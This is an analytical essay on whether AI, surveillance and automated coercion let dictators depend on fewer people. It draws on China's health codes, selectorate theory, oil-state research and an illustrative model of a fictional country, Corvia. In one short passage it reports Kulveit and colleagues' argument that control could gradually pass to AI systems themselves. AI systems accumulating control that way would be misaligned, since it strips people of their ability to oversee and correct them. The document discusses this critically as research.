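A camera can show whether a man is in the street after ten o'clock. It is much harder to tell whether an inspector checked a bridge properly, because a careless inspector may be lucky and a careful one may miss a crack. If the president threatened inspectors with prison whenever a bridge failed, careful inspectors would face nearly the same risk as careless ones. Some would quit, and others would close every bridge to be safe.

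Better software can move a task up the table by making the work easier to check. If the inspector had to photograph every joint and a program examined the pictures, the president could tell much more about how carefully the inspector had worked. Honesty is harder to enforce when the useful fact exists only in someone's head. An engineer who notices a new weakness in the power grid can keep quiet, and nobody will know there was anything to report. Initiative is also hard to enforce, because a record of what people did does not show what they could have thought of. A soldier ordered to advance under fire can also find good reasons to stay behind a wall.

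In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984), the economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argued that slave owners relied on pain for work that needed effort and was easy to watch, such as gang labour in fields. For work that needed care or skill, they tended to use rewards, sometimes including a chance of freedom. A craftsman who resents his owner can ruin expensive material and claim it was an accident.

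Studies of modern workplaces support the same conclusion. In research on employees described in Tyler's review, both rewards and punishments affected whether people followed rules, but job performance responded mainly to rewards. A ruler can also offer rewards, but they cost money and someone still has to recognise good work.

Monitoring can also weaken the willingness to obey that it is meant to supplement. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Haifa that began to fine parents for collecting children late. More parents came late, apparently because they saw lateness as something they could now buy, and the number did not fall when the centres abolished the fine. The fine was small, so a harsher one might have worked while it lasted. The lasting damage matters more to a ruler, because people who no longer feel obliged to obey may ignore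 him as soon as the cameras fail. Tyler similarly warns that surveillance can produce immediate compliance but has to continue indefinitely to maintain it.

This damage is avoidable. Tyler cites an experiment in which police trained in fair procedures heavily patrolled high-crime areas. Crime fell and people's opinion of the police improved. A dictator could copy much of the politeness but would find it harder to let people challenge an unfair decision.

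### China's health codes

China's covid health codes are an example of near-automatic enforcement. Hangzhou introduced one of the first in February 2020 through the Alipay payment app, and most of the country soon had similar systems. Software assigned each person a colour based on information about health, travel and contacts. A green code let its owner move about, while yellow or red normally meant staying at home or in quarantine. People had to show their code at stations, shops, offices and often their own housing compounds. By 2022, many cities also required a negative test every two or three days to keep the code usable.

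One change in a database could confine thousands of people without an arrest, but the system still needed huge numbers of workers to staff doors, carry out tests and deliver food.

At first, many people had good reason to cooperate. China had few covid deaths in 2020 and 2021, and the codes let most of the country lead a fairly normal life. This looks like Levi's bargain, since people accepted the restrictions in return for safety and could see that everyone else had to scan too. In 2022 the more infectious Omicron variant made it much harder for the government to keep its side of the bargain. Most of Shanghai's 25 million people spent about two months in lockdown that spring.

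Officials in Henan province then openly broke the bargain in June 2022 by giving red codes to depositors whose banks had frozen their money two months earlier. The disciplinary authority in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, later said that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, 871 of whom had not travelled to the city. It punished five officials. The red codes held the depositors off for only a few weeks. On 10 July, a large crowd of them gathered outside a branch of the central bank in Zhengzhou, where men in plain clothes beat them and dragged them away. The next day, regulators announced that repayments would begin.

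Anastasopoulos and Lian regard Henan as the clearest case of officials using the codes for political convenience. This use also weakened the codes as a threat. If a healthy person who follows the rules can get a red code for asking for their savings, the difference between p and q has shrunk.

On 24 November 2022, a fire in a block of flats in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people. Many Chinese people believed lockdown barriers had delayed the rescue, which officials denied. Protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities within days, and some protesters held up blank sheets of paper to avoid displaying forbidden words. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) write in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that the wider movement against lockdowns had been growing for months despite heavy censorship.

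The codes were of little use against these crowds. A red code keeps a person out of buildings and trains, but the protesters were already in the street. Losing freedom of movement was also a weak threat to people who had already spent weeks locked in their flats.

On 7 December the government let most infected people isolate at home and stopped most public places from checking codes. Officials who had described a "people's war" against the virus now said the virus had weakened. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of tightening and then suddenly loosening control "threshold whiplash". Meanwhile, censors removed discussion of the protests.

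It is hard to say how much the protests contributed. The government had already relaxed some rules on 11 November. By the end of the month it was recording about 40,000 new infections a day, more than ever before, and local governments were running out of money for tests. The protests probably brought forward a change that the spread of the virus would soon have forced anyway. But they showed that the government could not keep the whole population quiet, even with a system that could confine almost anyone.

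### When too many people refuse

A police force sized for scattered offenders can punish nearly all of them, and the likelihood of punishment keeps their number small. Suppose Corvia has 6,000 officers available to enforce a night curfew, each working an eight-hour shift. If an arrest takes four officers four hours, as in the earlier calculation, they can make 3,000 arrests a night. Suppose also that cameras identify everyone who goes out, and that the harm of being arrested is 50 times the benefit of going out.

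| People breaking the curfew | Share of population | Chance of arrest | Average cost of going out, if its benefit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.01% | 100% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.15% | 10% | 5 |
| 150,000 | 0.75% | 2% | 1 |
| 300,000 | 1.5% | 1% | 0.5 |
| 3,000,000 | 15% | 0.1% | 0.05 |

Going out is worth the risk only if more than 150,000 people do it, and each additional person makes it safer for the next. With the same police and cameras, the streets could therefore be almost empty or full, depending on what people expect others to do. If people ignore risks below 30 per cent, the threat starts to fail at only 10,000 people, or one Corvian in 2,000. The 30 per cent threshold comes from research on ordinary crime, so it may not apply to an uprising.

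More police would raise the tipping point only in proportion to the arrests they add. Doubling arrests to 6,000 a night moves it from 150,000 people to 300,000. Killing people in the street takes less time than arresting them, so a ruler with armed machines could raise the tipping point that way, with the consequences that Iran's crackdown showed.

Surveillance also gives the president two ways around the limit on arrests. The cameras keep a record, so the police could arrest 300,000 people over the next 100 days. This threat works only if people expect the regime to last that long, and they begin to doubt that during an uprising. The president could instead announce that the police will arrest the first 3,000 people who go out each night. Mark Kleiman, a crime policy scholar, recommended concentrating threats in a similar way against ordinary offenders in *When Brute Force Fails* (2009).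 If everybody believes the announcement, nobody wants to be among the first, and the street may stay empty even though the police could never arrest a large crowd. Cameras that record the time make the announcement more believable. The threat fails if enough people leave home at the same moment, or if a few thousand are angry enough to accept arrest.

Automated penalties are not limited by the number of officers a ruler has. A computer can freeze three million bank accounts almost as easily as three thousand. But if a ruler freezes the accounts of people who broke a curfew, their landlords, employers and local shops lose money too, including many who obeyed it. The account holders also have less reason to obey the next order.

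The German occupiers of Copenhagen tried a penalty of this kind in the summer of 1944. They had imposed an evening curfew after a wave of sabotage. Workers at a large shipyard began to go home early, saying the curfew left them no time in the evening to tend their allotments. The protest grew into a general strike, and people lit bonfires in the streets. The Germans surrounded the city and cut off its water, gas and electricity, and about 100 people died in the violence. The strike lasted several days and ended only after the Germans relaxed the curfew and took a hated unit of Danish collaborators off the streets.

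## Does a ruler still need the population's work and taxes?

The Copenhagen strike hurt the Germans partly because they needed the city's workers. It began at Burmeister & Wain, a shipyard that made engines for the German war effort. A ruler can more easily ignore a strike by people whose work he doesn't need, so a population's power over him depends partly on whether he needs its soldiers, workers and taxpayers.

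### Soldiers, strikers and the vote

Rulers who extend the vote give up some of their power. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arise and survive, gives the need for mass armies as one reason they did so. A king could promise tax relief to the men he sent to war, then break the promise when they came home. If the men could vote, they could punish a government that broke its promises, which made those promises easier to believe.

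In some countries, the dates fit a link between conscription and the vote. Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901 and gave nearly all men the vote in 1909, after a campaign with the slogan "one man, one vote, one gun". Britain began conscription in 1916 and two years later gave the vote to the roughly two-fifths of men who still lacked it, along with many women.

In *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (2018), Tony Ingesson and colleagues tested the idea on countries around the world since the Napoleonic Wars, and found that conscription tended to go with wider male suffrage. The comparison can't show whether conscription caused the wider suffrage, because countries that conscripted their men were often also building factories and schools, which could have strengthened demands for the vote. There are also exceptions. Prussia had conscription from 1814 but kept a voting system that favoured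 the rich until 1918, and New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without requiring them to fight.

Technology partly created the need for mass armies. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) studied 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Armies grew when railways made it possible to move and feed huge numbers of men, and shrank late in the twentieth century, when precise long-range weapons made large numbers of soldiers less useful. Most of Western Europe ended or suspended conscription after the Cold War, and no country there took away the vote as a result, which suggests that a right can last at least a few decades after the need that helped create it has gone.

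Industrial workers had a different kind of leverage, the strike. In April 1893 the Belgian parliament rejected universal male suffrage, and perhaps 200,000 people stopped work. Within a week, parliament gave every man over 25 a vote, although richer and better-educated men got two or three. A larger strike in 1902 won nothing, and Belgian men got equal votes only in 1919, after the First World War. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, an online essay, points out that strikes get much of their power from the economic losses they cause. If machines had done most of Belgium's work, a strike would have caused smaller losses, and parliament could have waited for hunger to end it.

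### How a leader responds to the threat of revolt

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith added the population's leverage to selectorate theory by letting people revolt and by distinguishing two kinds of revenue. Let A be revenue that needs little work from the population, such as oil income or foreign aid, which they call free resources. If t is the tax rate, N the number of taxpayers and f(g) what each of them produces when the government provides a quantity g of public goods, total revenue is

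A + tN × f(g).

Public goods have two opposite effects on a revolt. Freedom of assembly and a free press make it more likely to succeed, but people who already have a decent government gain less from overthrowing it. If ρ(g) is the chance of success, G(g) is what a citizen would gain from success and k is the cost of taking part, people stay at home when

ρ(g) × G(g) ≤ k.

Suppose a revolt in Corvia would have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding under heavy censorship, and success would be worth 100 to a citizen, so the expected gain from revolt is 5. Under the present rules, the chance is 40 per cent and success is worth 80, so the expected gain is 32. With full freedom to organise, the chance is 60 per cent but success is worth only 10, so the expected gain is 6. If a citizen loses 10 by taking part, people revolt only under the present rules. The president can prevent a revolt by suppressing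 freedoms or by making large concessions.

The ruler's choice depends on where his billion crowns of revenue come from. Suppose suppression cuts tax revenue by 40 per cent, because people produce less when they can't easily travel, meet or get news. Suppose also that concessions raise tax revenue by 10 per cent but cost 300 million crowns, some of which is paid to supporters who now have less to lose by defecting.

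| Revenue before the threat (millions of crowns) | Left after suppression | Left after concessions | Better for the president |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from taxes | 600 | 800 | Concessions |
| 500 from taxes, 500 from oil | 800 | 750 | Suppression |
| 200 from taxes, 800 from oil | 920 | 720 | Suppression |

On these numbers, he concedes only if taxes bring in more than 600 million crowns. Income from machines that needed no Corvian labour would have the same effect as oil. Better surveillance could change his choice even without such income. If the police could stop people organising while letting them travel and trade, suppression might cut tax revenue by only 10 per cent. That would leave 900 million crowns in the first row, so a president who lived entirely on taxes would also choose suppression.

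Whether a leader suppresses or concedes also affects the size of the coalition. After suppression, supporters depend more on private rewards, and those who survive a purge gain more from it. A leader who concedes pays for public goods to satisfy the population and private goods to satisfy supporters. A larger coalition makes this easier because its members also want public goods, so a leader who starts to concede may end up democratising.

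To test the theory, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith built an index of the freedoms that help people organise, covering 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. They counted the threat of revolt as growing if protests, riots, strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions had become more common over five years. When the threat was growing, oil or aid worth 10 per cent of GDP reduced the index five years later by about a fifth of a standard deviation in countries with the smallest coalitions. It had no significant effect in those with the largest.

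This evidence supports the theory's claim about revenue better than its claim about revolt. The estimated effect of oil was slightly larger when the threat was falling, although the theory predicts no effect then. General strikes also count towards both the index of freedom and the measure of threat, which the paper calls primitive. Its measure of coalition size is the coarse one from the 2003 book.

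In a companion paper, *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith examined whether non-tax revenue helps leaders stay in office. For leaders with small coalitions, non-tax revenue worth 10 per cent of GDP cut the risk of removal by about half, and oil worth 10 per cent of GDP cut it by about 20 per cent. Neither helped leaders with large coalitions. The estimates for oil and aid were not statistically significant when the two were tested together.

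The paper also examined the effect of earthquakes, which a leader cannot prevent by changing policy. A serious earthquake raised protest by about a fifth of a standard deviation in countries with the smallest coalitions and had no effect in those with large ones. Moving one step up a three-step scale of press freedom raised protest slightly more than an earthquake did, so dictators have some reason to fear a free press.

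Leaders can also be threatened by their own elites. Smith (2023) finds that the direction in which a country's institutions change depends on whether the masses or the elites are the greater danger, and that institutions become highly volatile when both are dangerous. If machines made mass revolt hopeless, a ruler would mainly have to deal with the elites.

### Does oil keep dictators in power?

Oil states are the nearest thing to a test of what happens when a government doesn't need its people's work. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were markedly less democratic. Ross suggested that oil revenue let their governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for large security forces. He concluded in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013) that there was robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian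 regimes more durable.

Comparing countries makes it hard to isolate the effect of oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, differs from Denmark in many other ways, and might have been a monarchy without oil. Haber and Menaldo (2009) therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800 for some. They found that growing dependence on resources did not undermine democracy or make transitions to it less complete.

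In *The big oil change*, Andersen and Ross (2012) replied that this might have been true before the 1970s but had not been since about 1980. Foreign companies had taken much of the profit from oil in poorer countries until governments seized control of the oil in the 1970s. This explanation fits the theory well, because oil can free a ruler from his taxpayers only if he gets the money.

*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries whose oil production had fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. Many countries without oil also became more democratic in the same decades, so the comparison with the general trend is more useful. After 15 years, the producers had gained an average of 9 percentage points relative to that trend, and larger producers had gained about 20.

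Researchers still dispute the resource curse. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that others have mistaken the results of particular historical events in the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide effect. The evidence still favours a limited version of Ross's claim, that oil money has helped existing autocracies last since the 1970s. It gives much less reason to expect new oil wealth to destroy an established democracy.

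### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI that can do nearly all human work. Governments and companies now invest in people because educated, healthy people earn them money. If AI earned the money instead, schools and hospitals would bring no return, and the powerful would lose their reason to pay for them. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because AI does not run out and oil states still need people to run the economy, the army and the government.

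One suggestion is to watch where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average rich OECD country's revenue in 2022, while oil provided about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. Norway shows that revenue that doesn't depend on the population's work need not ruin a country, but it was a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it found oil.

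Two dictatorships in Drago and Laine's essay are harder to explain by revenue alone. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, according to the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. They also report that child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that the threat of revolt made Oman's ruler share the money. Drago and Laine reply that rulers with AI could spot nearly every threat early and defeat armed uprisings with drones, so they would not need to share.

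That reply depends on automated coercion working well, so the economic argument depends more on the police and the army than it seems to. Drago and Laine also give too little weight to voting. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom neither work nor fight, partly because pensioners vote. People without jobs could defend their incomes by voting too, as long as elections still decided who governed.

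In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that elections would be enough. They argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human participation. As AI replaces people, the systems stop depending on them. Voters and consumers then lose influence too, as AI companies use their wealth to shape laws and opinion, and officials rely on AI to draft and interpret rules that few citizens understand.

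This can happen without anyone planning it, because each company or government that hands work to AI may only be trying to keep up with its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues think control could eventually pass to the AI systems themselves. In that case, even a ruler who no longer depended on his subjects might not be in charge. The argument is strongest as an account of incentives, but it gives no way to estimate how fast people would lose influence or how much labour AI would have to replace first.

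Von Knebel concludes that automating labour, with the inequality it could bring, threatens democracy more than automating the military or cheaper repression does. Elites who don't need educated workers have less to gain from democracy, and they have more to lose if a poor majority can vote to tax them. But this ranking is a judgement based on a review of other research, and von Knebel did not measure the two effects against each other. The review also focuses on transitions that leaders began or helped, and leaves out revolutions, where it matters most whether soldiers will fire. In an existing dictatorship like Corvia, the army may well matter more.

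### Where AI income differs from oil income

Like oil, AI needs a great deal of capital and relatively few workers, and much of the profit goes to a few owners. But while a ruler can use oil money to pay police, AI may be able to do some of the police work itself.

AI income is also harder for most rulers to obtain than oil income. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) points out that multinational AI companies can move ownership of their software to low-tax countries, which can't be done with an oilfield. The most advanced chips and models are concentrated in a few countries. Corvia has neither, so it would be like a country that imports oil.

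Suppose Corvian firms replace workers who earned a billion crowns a year and paid 200 million of it in tax. The firms pay a foreign company 300 million a year for AI to do the work, and keep the other 700 million as extra profit. Taxed at the same 20 per cent rate, that profit brings the president 140 million, which is 60 million less than before. He also now depends on a few hundred owners, who can move their money abroad more easily than the workers could.

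Irwin and colleagues propose that governments tax AI services where people use them. This would help countries that import AI, but only final consumers would pay the tax, so revenue would still depend on people having money to spend. Dictatorships that host data centres, as the United Arab Emirates does, have a better chance of funding themselves from AI. They sell land and electricity to foreign companies much as an oil state sells drilling rights.

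Even a ruler whose income came from AI data centres would depend on trade in a way that an oil exporter does not. Oil can stay in the ground without spoiling, but a data centre needs new foreign chips every few years to remain competitive. It also needs constant power, so a few dozen grid engineers could have more leverage over the ruler than a hundred thousand office workers replaced by AI.

### Labour's share of income

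Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of the American economy at about 60 per cent and say it has been stable for more than a century. That figure includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. A narrower measure, which counts only employees' pay and benefits, is lower and has been less stable.

On the narrower measure, the share fell from about 58 per cent in 1970 to about 53 per cent in 2019, before language models could do much office work. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions, more dominant companies and earlier kinds of automation. AI may have lowered the share since then, but a fall alone would not show how much AI had contributed. Total pay can also rise while its share falls if profits grow faster.

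Workers may still pay most of the taxes when labour's share of income falls. A government stops depending on them only if it can tax the profits that replace their wages.

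## How few loyal people would be enough?

A ruler who could live without his subjects' work and taxes would still need people to run the apparatus that controls them. No government has automated a whole apparatus like this, so any estimate of how many people would remain rests on assumptions. The estimate below uses invented numbers for Corvia, so it can't predict the size of a real police force, but it can show which assumptions matter most.

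### An illustrative headcount

Suppose that 60,000 of Corvia's 100,000 security employees spend most of their time watching people, 15,000 judge what the watchers report, and 25,000 arrest, guard and fight. Technicians who maintain today's equipment count with the people who use it. If machines take over a share a of the watching, b of the judging and c of the physical work, and M new people maintain the machines, the headcount left is

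60,000(1 − a) + 15,000(1 − b) + 25,000(1 − c) + M.

Suppose machines do 95 per cent of the watching, 80 per cent of the judging and 20 per cent of the physical work, and that they need 1,000 new maintainers. That leaves 3,000 watchers, 3,000 judges, 20,000 people doing physical work and the 1,000 maintainers, or 27,000 in all. About three quarters of them do physical work, up from a quarter.

The shares differ because AI has so far replaced mental work more easily than physical work. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) lists the automation of cognitive rather than physical tasks among the features that distinguish AI from earlier machinery. The physical equivalent would be a mobile robot that could do a wide range of jobs in homes and factories. Robots would also take longer to deploy, because each one has to be built, while a government can copy a program to every camera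 in the country in a day.

*The Digital Dictators* (2020), a Foreign Affairs essay by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, argues that software lets regimes watch more people with far fewer resources, since they don't have to pay a program to read text messages. That supports a high figure for watching, although the computers and the people who maintain them still cost money.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the other three as they were.

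| Assumption | Less favourable to the ruler | Headcount | More favourable to the ruler | Headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching automated | 80% | 36,000 | 99% | 24,600 |
| Judging automated | 50% | 31,500 | 95% | 24,750 |
| Physical work automated | None | 32,000 | 95% | 8,250 |
| New maintainers | 10,000 | 36,000 | 500 | 26,500 |

Physical work affects the number of loyal people a ruler needs far more than anything else. Even if software did all of the watching and judging, the ruler would still need 21,000 people, nearly all of them working on what Lian calls the last mile.

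The figure of 8,250 also assumes that robots rarely break. It requires machines to replace 23,750 of the 25,000 people who arrest, guard and fight. If it took one machine to replace each person, and every two machines needed one maintainer, as in the earlier drone example, Corvia would need almost 12,000 more maintainers, bringing the headcount to about 20,000.

The estimate also assumes that the amount of work stays the same, which may be its least realistic assumption. Xinjiang hired police in large numbers after it introduced big-data surveillance. If better surveillance doubled the number of people Corvia's police had to visit, question or arrest, the physical work would take 40,000 people and the total would rise to 47,000. An emergency would also add work. In the earlier calculation, holding 2,000 road junctions day and night took 50,000 people, so 27,000 could handle a quiet year but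 could not enforce a national curfew.

### Who could stop the system by refusing?

The president could dismiss 73,000 people and still need every one of his 200 supporters. As long as 20,000 people, many of them armed, carry out the physical work, their officers can remove him. If he also comes to depend on 50 experts who keep the cameras, models and communications running, his coalition grows from 200 to 250 while his payroll shrinks by almost three quarters.

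To shrink the coalition, the ruler has to automate the forces that could reach the palace. Suppose that machines do 95 per cent of the physical work, including guarding him, and that the officers who used to guard him have lost their posts. If income from oil or machines also lets him ignore the bankers, party bosses and governors, he needs only the 50 experts.

Those experts can demand more when fewer other people could do their jobs. If only 60 people in Corvia understood the system well enough to fill its 50 posts, eleven refusals would leave the president with 49 experts, and the system would begin to fail. Eleven people can easily agree to refuse together, while thousands of police officers would have to refuse on the same day to do as much damage. If 100,000 people could do the experts' work, the president would only need to spend some time recruiting replacements for the eleven.

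### When a smaller coalition costs more

Selectorate theory gives a way to put a price on this difference. In the simplified version with private goods only, the share of revenue that a ruler must spend on supporters is (1 − δ)/(1 − δW/S). W is now the 50 experts and S is everyone who could replace them. With the same discount factor as before, 0.9, and revenue of 1 billion crowns a year, the results are:

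| People able to do the work (S) | W/S | Share of revenue spent on the experts | Pay per expert (crowns a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 100% | 20 million |
| 60 | 0.83 | 40% | 8 million |
| 100 | 0.5 | 18% | 3.6 million |
| 500 | 0.1 | 11% | 2.2 million |
| 100,000 | 0.0005 | 10% | 2 million |

With 60 qualified people, the president has to spend 400 million crowns a year on 50 supporters, whereas he used to spend about 101 million on 200. The smaller coalition costs more because the loyalty norm has nearly disappeared. A general who joined a challenger had one chance in a hundred of a place in the next coalition, but an expert has five chances in six, since any new ruler will need almost all the experts.

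The president therefore has a strong reason to train replacements. Raising the number of qualified people from 60 to 100 would save him 218 million crowns a year. The experts can calculate this too, and only they can teach the newcomers. They could teach slowly or keep the most useful knowledge out of the manuals.

Doubt about future pay also raises a ruler's bill more when supporters are scarce. If supporters think they have a 10 per cent chance of being off the payroll in any later year, the bill for the old coalition rises only from 10 to 11 per cent of revenue. The same doubt raises the bill for the 60 experts from 40 per cent to about 63 per cent, because an expert's prospects under the president are then hardly better than under a stranger. A political crisis can create such doubt quickly. Zeilberger cites Hosni Mubarak, whose supporters in Egypt saw their prospects under him and under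 a successor reverse in less than a month in 2011.

In the extreme case, a ruler needs only one other person, such as the executive who controls his AI, and cannot replace that person. W/S is then 1, and under the formula, that person receives the whole budget. The ruler pays nothing for loyalty only if he needs nobody, as in the one-person coup that Forethought considers possible.

These results exaggerate the experts' power because the model assumes that any single defection brings down the leader, while the president of Corvia could lose ten experts before the system began to fail. The model also includes rewards but no punishments, and rulers have sometimes forced scarce specialists to work. Stalin's police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937 and put him to work in a prison design bureau, where he and other prisoners designed a successful bomber. A test pilot could tell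 Stalin whether the bomber flew, but it is much harder to find out whether a prisoner has left a hidden fault in a surveillance system.

AI could also do more of the experts' work, which would have much the same effect as adding qualified people and would bring the bill back towards 10 per cent. The estimate of 40 per cent therefore applies only while the system is too complicated for most people to run and AI cannot yet run it alone, and nobody knows how long that would last.

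### Plotting and watching in a small group

A small coalition makes conspiracy easier because fewer people have to keep quiet. Suppose a plot requires just over half of the coalition and each plotter independently has a 3 per cent chance of giving it away. The table compares this with a 20 per cent chance, which might apply if the ruler watched his supporters much more closely.

| Size of coalition | Plotters needed | Plot stays secret at 3% risk per plotter | Plot stays secret at 20% risk per plotter |
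|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 101 | 5% | Practically never |
| 50 | 26 | 45% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 6 | 83% | 26% |

A small group is also easier to watch closely. If each round-the-clock post needs five people, following 200 supporters takes 1,000 people and following ten takes 50. The supporters can watch one another too, since each knows all the rest and may gain from a rival's fall. Zeilberger describes this kind of rivalry in the Derg, the council of soldiers that took power in Ethiopia in 1974. Its factions jailed and killed one another, and by the end of the decade nearly all of its chief founders were among the victims.

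However, discovering a plot helps a ruler only if he can do without the plotters. If 26 of the 50 experts conspire and the president finds out, he can arrest at most ten of them before he has to start closing parts of the system. He would have to keep paying the rest even though he knew they were disloyal.

In the old coalition, by contrast, the president could replace a disloyal general within days. Better information about supporters therefore helps a ruler most when there are already plenty of substitutes for them and their position is weak.

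### Has surveillance already narrowed coalitions?

Evidence on this question is recent and limited. Félix, Duarte and colleagues note in *Political survival in autocracies in the AI era* that researchers have linked AI to lower unrest but still lack a comprehensive theory of how it affects the survival of autocracies.

The most direct evidence comes from *When Algorithms Replace Parties* (Martínez Pérez, 2026), a conference paper on 65 authoritarian regimes between 2000 and 2023. It combines an index of AI surveillance, covering technologies such as facial recognition and predictive policing, with data on political parties and their leaders. The regressions compare each regime with itself over time and account for changes that affected all regimes in the same year. As regimes adopted AI surveillance, their ruling coalitions shrank, leaders gained more personal power, and opposition parties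 held fewer seats.

The proposed explanation concerns watching the elite rather than replacing it. When coalition members know that the ruler can see their messages and meetings, they talk less to one another and hide what they think. This makes it harder for them to bargain together, so the ruler can manage with fewer of them. In a version for a September 2026 conference, Martínez Pérez emphasizes this loss of bargaining power more. The theory also implies that surveillance can weaken a small coalition, while the calculation for Corvia's experts implies that automation can strengthen it. Both could happen in the same country if its ministers lost influence while its engineers gained it.

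Martínez Pérez also finds that local party organisations became stronger where AI surveillance spread, and argues that rulers used them to control territory. A ruler may therefore need fewer people at the top but just as many in the provinces, which fits the difference between coalition and headcount.

The two conference abstracts give the direction of these effects but not their size, so coalitions may have shrunk a lot or hardly at all. It's also unclear whether surveillance shrinks coalitions or rulers buy surveillance because their coalitions have shrunk. A ruler who has just purged his generals has more enemies and fewer friends to warn him about them, so he has good reason to buy it. Comparing a regime with itself over time removes the influence of things that never change, such as geography, but doesn't solve this problem. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to deal with a similar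 problem in China, but nobody has found an equivalent for purges.

Measurement may be an even bigger problem. A fall from 200 supporters to 50 in a country of 20 million would probably not show up in any existing measure of coalition size. Experts might also rate a ruler as more dominant because they have read about the regime's cameras, which would create a correlation between surveillance and dominance even if the ruler's coalition had not changed.

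### What rulers do with better information

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) has stronger evidence on the related question of whether surveillance changes how governments treat people outside the coalition. In Xu's theory, a dictator who can't tell radical opponents from moderate ones has to buy off everybody with welfare and other public goods. If surveillance identifies the radicals, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

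Xu tested this on about 3,000 Chinese counties as they joined the Golden Shield Project, a police system that linked population databases with internet monitoring, identity checks at stations and hotels, and later street cameras. About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005, and roughly 280 finished later. Xu compared spending changes in the two groups and estimated that, after 2005, counties in the early group spent 3.6 to 11.6 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have. The range comes from two methods that are likely to err in opposite directions. The central government paid for most of the surveillance system itself, so the increase mainly reflects other police and court work.

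Arrests rose as well. Xu used records of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017 to study the second phase, in which 660 counties and city districts tried out camera systems. The cameras led to about 0.1 more political prisoners a year in each pilot county. The average was 0.13, so the number nearly doubled. By 2017 the difference between pilot counties and the rest had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that people had learned to hide.

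Welfare spending grew by about 31 million yuan less per county than it otherwise would have, farm spending by about 10 million less, and security spending by about 29 million more. The combined shortfall in welfare and farm spending was larger than the extra security spending, which suggests that counties had not simply moved money from welfare and farming to security.

Xu checked for reverse causation. Before the systems were complete, spending and arrests had changed in similar ways in both groups of counties, and past political arrests did not predict which counties became pilots. Some of the results on public goods are less persuasive. Grain output grew almost 5 per cent less in pilot counties, which Xu attributes to weaker government support for farming, but towns spreading over farmland could also explain this.

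The study did not measure coalition size. In the terms of selectorate theory, it found that local governments provided fewer public goods once they could identify opponents, and this could happen even if the coalition stayed the same size. The same caution applies to *Targeting Loyalty*, Martínez Pérez's companion paper on the same 65 regimes, which found that AI surveillance went with less universal welfare and more clientelism, the exchange of favours for political support. Selectorate theory predicts such a shift from public to private goods when a coalition shrinks, but Xu's explanation predicts it too.

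Xu also suggests that surveillance lets dictators rely less on soldiers and so lowers the risk of a military takeover. Evidence for this would come much closer to showing that dictators need fewer supporters, but Xu left the question for future research.

### Do digital dictatorships last longer?

If surveillance let rulers depend on fewer people, their regimes might last longer. Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that digital autocracies had become "far more durable" than both their predecessors and less technologically capable regimes (quoted in Institute for Security and Technology, 2020).

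Their own statistics support a weaker claim. In *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) built an index from experts' ratings of how far governments censored, monitored and shut down the internet and social media. Between 2001 and 2017, about 3.7 per cent of autocratic regimes collapsed each year. When the researchers compared regimes with one another, an increase of one unit in the index, slightly more than a standard deviation, was associated with a risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower. When they looked at changes within the same regime over time, the effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. The first result also lost significance when they used other standard methods.

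The most natural reading is that stable dictatorships use more digital repression, perhaps because they have the money and organisation for it. With only 41 collapses in the sample, the analysis could also easily miss a modest benefit. The index doesn't measure armed machines or who belongs to the coalition.

Increases in digital repression lowered the chance of at least one protest in a given year by four to six percentage points, from an average of 58 per cent. They were also associated with more torture and political killing. Frantz and colleagues conclude that digital tools complement violence by helping the police choose their targets. If so, software that replaces watchers may leave just as much work for the people who make arrests.

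Fewer protests would also change which threats a ruler has to worry about. Of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, coups ended about a third and protests ended 16 per cent. Of those that fell between 2001 and 2017, coups ended about 9 per cent and protests ended 23 per cent. A regime that used machines to suppress protest would remove what has recently been the greater danger, but it would still face the people close enough to carry out a coup.

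### Paying for the machines

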